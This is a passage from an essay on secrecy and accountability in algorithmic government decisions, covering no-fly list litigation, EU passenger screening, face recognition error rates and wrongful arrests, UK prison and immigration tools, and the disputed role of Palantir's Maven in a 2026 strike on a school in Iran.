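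Thirteen other people, all American citizens or permanent residents, challenged the government's complaints procedure, which ended with a letter that didn't reveal whether they were on the list. In *Latif v. Holder* (2014), Judge Anna Brown ruled that the procedure violated due process. The government had to find a way to give them reasons, for example by providing an unclassified summary or disclosing the secret material to a lawyer with a security clearance.

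Since 2015, Americans who have been denied boarding have been able to ask whether they are on the No Fly List. They may get an unclassified summary of the reasons, if the government thinks it can provide one, and can reply in writing. An appeals court upheld this procedure in *Kashem v. Barr* (2019), even though the government had withheld some of its reasons and evidence and had offered no live hearing. The government therefore has a duty to give reasons, but it decides how much to disclose.

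The government can also try to avoid a ruling by taking someone off the No Fly List. It removed Yonas Fikre in 2016, without saying why he had been on it, and argued that his lawsuit was moot. In 2024 the US Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, because the government had not shown that it wouldn't put him back on the list if he did the same things again.

### Screening air passengers in Europe

European countries also look for suspects who are not on any list. Under a 2016 EU directive, airlines send the authorities passenger data, such as itineraries and payment details. Software checks the data against police databases and criteria meant to pick out possible terrorists and serious criminals, and officials then review each match. In 2018 and 2019, they found that at least five out of six people flagged were false matches.

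In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the directive but interpreted it very narrowly. The directive requires officials to set the criteria in advance. The commentary *A Directive altered beyond recognition* quotes the court's conclusion that this requirement rules out self-learning systems that can change the criteria, or their weights, without human intervention or review. The court also ruled them out because they can be so opaque that nobody can tell why the software flagged a particular passenger, which could deprive people of their right to an effective judicial remedy.

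The ruling is less clear about a model that learns once and then stays fixed. Such a model doesn't modify itself, so the words about self-learning may not cover it. But a large neural network is just as hard to understand after training, so the argument from remedies still applies to it.

The court allowed the criteria to be kept from a passenger during the administrative procedure, but she must be able to understand how they work well enough to decide whether to sue. If she sues, the judge must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria and how the program works. She must be able to examine them too, unless that would threaten state security.

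### How often does face recognition get it wrong?

*Gender Shades*, a 2018 paper by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, was the study of darker-skinned women that divided the audience at the first FAT\* conference. They collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, sorted them by sex and skin tone, and asked three commercial programs whether each showed a man or a woman. These are the shares of wrong answers:

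| Company | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

These figures are error rates for guessing a person's sex, though people still quote them as rates of mistaken identity. They are also out of date. When researchers repeated the test within about a year, the error rate for darker-skinned women had dropped to 1.5% for Microsoft, 4.1% for Face++ and 17% for IBM.

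In December 2025 the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, reported on the program that police use to identify people by searching the national database of custody photographs. When the person wasn't in the database, searches at a low threshold still returned a match 0.04% of the time for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for black people. The rate for black women was 9.9%.

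Police can reduce these errors by raising the threshold, but then they also miss more of the people they want. According to police documents reported by the *Guardian*, forces raised it in 2024 and the share of searches producing a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. The forces complained about losing leads, and police chiefs reversed the change within weeks.

In its letter *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both houses of Parliament, asked the Home Secretary about a replacement program. A minister had told the committee that the NPL had found settings at which the new program showed no statistically significant bias. The committee asked whether police had to use those settings. This matters because the NPL can certify a setting but an officer or a force may choose another. The committee also asked how many people police had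 arrested after a mistaken identification, and whether the Home Office, the interior ministry, was keeping count.

Live cameras, which compare passers-by with a watch list, can be unfair in a different way. Cambridge academics sent 188 actors past police cameras in Chelmsford. The system recognised about half of those on the watch list and very rarely picked out the wrong person. It was more likely to recognise black participants than others. If this difference persists, a wanted black person is more likely to be caught than a wanted white one, and that unfairness needs a different remedy from false matches.

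### Why a match is not a reason for arrest

A face recognition program scores how similar two photographs are and reports a match when the score passes a threshold. Suppose it compares a shop camera's image of a thief with a database of 10 million people, and wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons. Even at that low rate, each search produces about ten false matches. If the thief is in the database and the program finds him, he is one of about 11 candidates. If he isn't in the database, all of the candidates are innocent, and some may still have very high scores.

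Even a perfectly faithful explanation of a facial recognition match would show the police only that two faces look alike, for example by highlighting the jaw and the distance between the eyes. To arrest someone, they need a reason to think that person was at the scene of the crime.

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 for stealing watches from a shop in 2018. A search with a blurred image from the shop's camera had returned his old driving licence photograph as the ninth-best match. Police put it in a photo line-up and showed it to a security contractor who had watched the video but had never seen the thief in person. She picked Williams, and he spent about 30 hours in custody. The line-up mostly repeated the evidence from the search, because the program had already searched a huge number of faces for ones resembling the man in the video, and a person comparing them with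 the same video was quite likely to choose one of them.

Detroit settled with Williams in June 2024 for $300,000 and agreed to new rules that a court can enforce for four years. Police may not arrest someone on a face recognition result alone, or on a line-up that follows directly from one. They need independent evidence linking the suspect to the crime before they hold a line-up. The city also agreed to audit its cases back to 2017. Detroit police had made similar arrests of at least two other black people, including Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant.

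British police are supposed to treat a facial recognition match as intelligence, not evidence, but some officers don't know that. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) summarises the *Guardian*'s coverage of a November report by the police inspectorate. The inspectorate found that some investigators made too few further enquiries, and that in a small number of cases officers relied too heavily on a match. Others searched with blurred images or pictures containing several faces. The committee's letter mentions an Asian man whom police arrested for a burglary 100 miles away after a false match. Police might have cleared him sooner by asking where he had been that day than by testing the software.

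Asress Gikay (2026) defends facial recognition against calls for a ban and points out that London's police used live cameras to arrest over 900 wanted people in one year. That is a good argument for letting police use matches as leads. It is compatible with Detroit's rules, which let police follow a lead but specify what else they need.

### Prisons and borders

The Joint Committee on Human Rights' wider-ranging report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (14 September 2026), warns that people often don't know that AI affects them and that it is unclear why an opaque system produced its result, so they may have no effective remedy. Its examples include face scanning in public places and the profiling of prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect black and minority ethnic people.

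The Prison Reform Trust (2025), a charity, described two of the prison tools in evidence to the committee. One uses a prisoner's age, record of violence in custody and time served to estimate how many violent incidents he will be involved in over the next year. It supports about 133,000 decisions a year on security categories, which affect how prisoners live and how they progress towards release. The other tool recommends a category when someone enters prison, and staff can override the recommendation. This tool uses law enforcement data that the government has not specified.

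The first tool's inputs are easy to understand, so a prisoner's main difficulty may be with the data. The Prison Reform Trust reports that staff copy wrong information from one assessment to the next, and suspects that biased intelligence about minority ethnic and Muslim men pushes them into higher categories. The prison service found that the category tool did not appear to increase this disparity, but it didn't reduce it either. A prisoner told that "intelligence" had raised his category would have a faithful explanation but couldn't challenge it, because he couldn't see what an informant or officer had written.

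The committee wants a new AI law and a regulator. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that high-risk systems would need approval in advance, and that organisations would have to disclose when they use AI and give a "full and comprehensible explanation of what it is being used for". From an explanation of a system's purpose, a prisoner would learn that software helps to set his category, but not why he was given that category. The committee's own summary, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), adds that merely having a human in the loop does not amount to meaningful involvement.

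Immigration authorities are even more secretive. Open Rights Group, a campaign group, complains in *AI being embedded across immigration system in 'near total secrecy'* that British officials routinely cite national security when they refuse requests for information or black out the answers. In *Automated Discrimination*, Chiusi (2026) describes one of the tools, which prioritises immigration cases, as opaque. But the Home Office's tests of software that guesses the age of young asylum seekers are known, and the software did worse for some groups, notably Africans, according to Human Rights Watch's *The UK's Discriminatory AI Experiment on Child Refugees* (2026). The government still plans to use it from 2027. A child wrongly classed as an adult could at least cite those tests in an appeal.

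On 4 November the government promised a law on police face recognition and an independent watchdog (Home Office, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, 2026). Researchers at PROBabLE Futures (2026) had proposed that a regulator approve high-risk uses, including covert ones, beforehand. Covert uses need such approval most, because people can't complain about a search they don't know about. Mark Rowley, the head of London's police, argued in June that forces shouldn't have to wait for legislation whenever they want a new technology. Cardoso (2026), in *Police use of AI*, agrees that waiting each time would be impractical, but points to a new PROBabLE Futures map showing over 70 AI tools already in use across England and Wales.

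### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit a girls' school in the Iranian town of Minab. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's summary of a Bloomberg investigation, cites reports of 150 to 175 deaths, at least 123 of them children. Within weeks, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) connected the strike with the American military's growing use of AI.

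That use is well established. The Maven system, built by the software company Palantir, combines satellite images and other intelligence to help officers find and manage targets. *Newsweek* reported in November that Maven had helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, an average of about one every 86 seconds. However, many teams work at once, and planners may have chosen some targets long before the strikes.

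Maven's role in this strike is disputed. Bloomberg's sources were officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review. According to *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, a French account of Bloomberg's article, investigators concluded that wrong intelligence, outdated images and excessive use of Maven had all contributed. The headlines of both summaries attribute the strike to AI, which overstates a finding that it was one of several contributing causes. *Outlook India* reported in September that Palantir said there was no evidence its software was at fault.

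Maven reportedly ran Claude, Anthropic's AI model, at the time. *The Next Web* reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. Amodei also said that a human makes the final decision. A supplier that doesn't know whether the military used its model for a strike can't explain the strike or correct the model.

The published accounts fit at least two explanations. Analysts may have put the building on a target list years ago and Maven merely passed the old entry on, in which case the main failure was not keeping the intelligence up to date. Or Maven may have picked the building out from old data and an officer approved it without checking, in which case the main failure was in how the military used the software. The military's records should show which explanation is closer to the truth, if they include the date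 of each image, who or what proposed the target, and how long the reviewer looked at it. Until someone outside the military sees those records, officials can blame the software, Palantir can blame the data, and the officer who approved the strike may become its moral crumple zone.

*Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* (The Jerusalem Post), citing CNN, reports that the Pentagon's investigation began in March and included interviews with service members involved in the strike, but that the military delayed a related intelligence review. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that members of Congress demanded the findings in July. The Pentagon had not released them by 26 November.

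### When is secrecy justified?

Each of the usual arguments for secrecy justifies less secrecy than governments tend to claim. These arguments are that openness would help people evade the system, would expose sources or would slow down urgent decisions.

Publishing screening rules can help people evade them. If software flags people who pay cash for a last-minute ticket, a smuggler who knows this will book early and pay by card. But error rates, such as the results the NPL published by race and sex, don't help criminals avoid detection. Refusing to confirm that someone is on the no-fly list protects very little, because people can find out whether they are on it by trying to board a plane.

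The need to protect sources is a much stronger argument for secrecy. If the state tells a man that it suspects him because of what he said at dinner on 3 May, he may know which guest informed on him. Even a short summary can then endanger the informant, and no choice of explanation method will help.

Urgency can justify acting on a decision before explaining it. An officer defending a ship against a missile has no time to write anything down. But software can save its inputs and outputs automatically, so urgency can't justify the lack of a record afterwards, or nine months of silence about the findings.

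Secrecy can also hide embarrassing mistakes. In Ibrahim's case, the information the government fought for so long to keep secret included a badly completed form. A judge who has only the government's word can't tell a case like this from one in which disclosure would put an informant at risk.

### Checking a secret from the inside

One remedy for secrecy is to let a judge see everything in a closed hearing, and European judges reviewing passenger screening must have that access. This doesn't solve the problem of complexity, since a judge who reads every weight of a neural network will still not learn why it flagged a passenger. A secret system therefore needs an interpretable model even more than a public one does. One judge may have only an afternoon to examine it, whereas thousands of outsiders can test a public system over the years. Judges also need technical help, which Wisconsin's court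 refused when it was offered.

Since 1997, Britain has used security-cleared special advocates to represent people in closed hearings, first on deportation and later in other cases. These lawyers can see and challenge the secret evidence, but after seeing it they generally can't discuss the case with the person they represent. Suppose the evidence places a man at a meeting in Leeds on a day when he was in hospital. He doesn't know he needs to mention the hospital, and his advocate can't ask him where he was. In 2009 Britain's highest court ruled that people under control orders, which restricted terrorism suspects' movements, must be told enough about the allegations to give their advocates useful instructions. Such disclosure would help the man in this example only if it included the place and date of the meeting.

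Inspectors can look at many cases at once, so they may find faults that no single complaint would reveal. In 2009 the US Justice Department's inspector general examined how the FBI managed its entries on the terrorist watch list. In the cases reviewed, the FBI had failed to nominate 15% of the suspects it should have, and had removed people late in 72% of closed investigations. The report made both failures public without naming a suspect. But inspectors usually recommend changes and can't order them, and a person wrongly on the list may never learn that the statistics include her.

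For military strikes, where nobody can appeal beforehand, the best remedy is a thorough record and a published account. The American military published such an account after one of its aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015, killing 42 people. It released a redacted report of about 3,000 pages less than seven months later. According to the report, the crew took off without the list of protected sites, found that the coordinates led to an empty field, and then mistook the hospital for the intended building nearby. Sixteen people faced disciplinary measures, but none faced criminal charges. Doctors Without Borders, which ran the hospital, still wanted an independent inquiry because the military had investigated itself.
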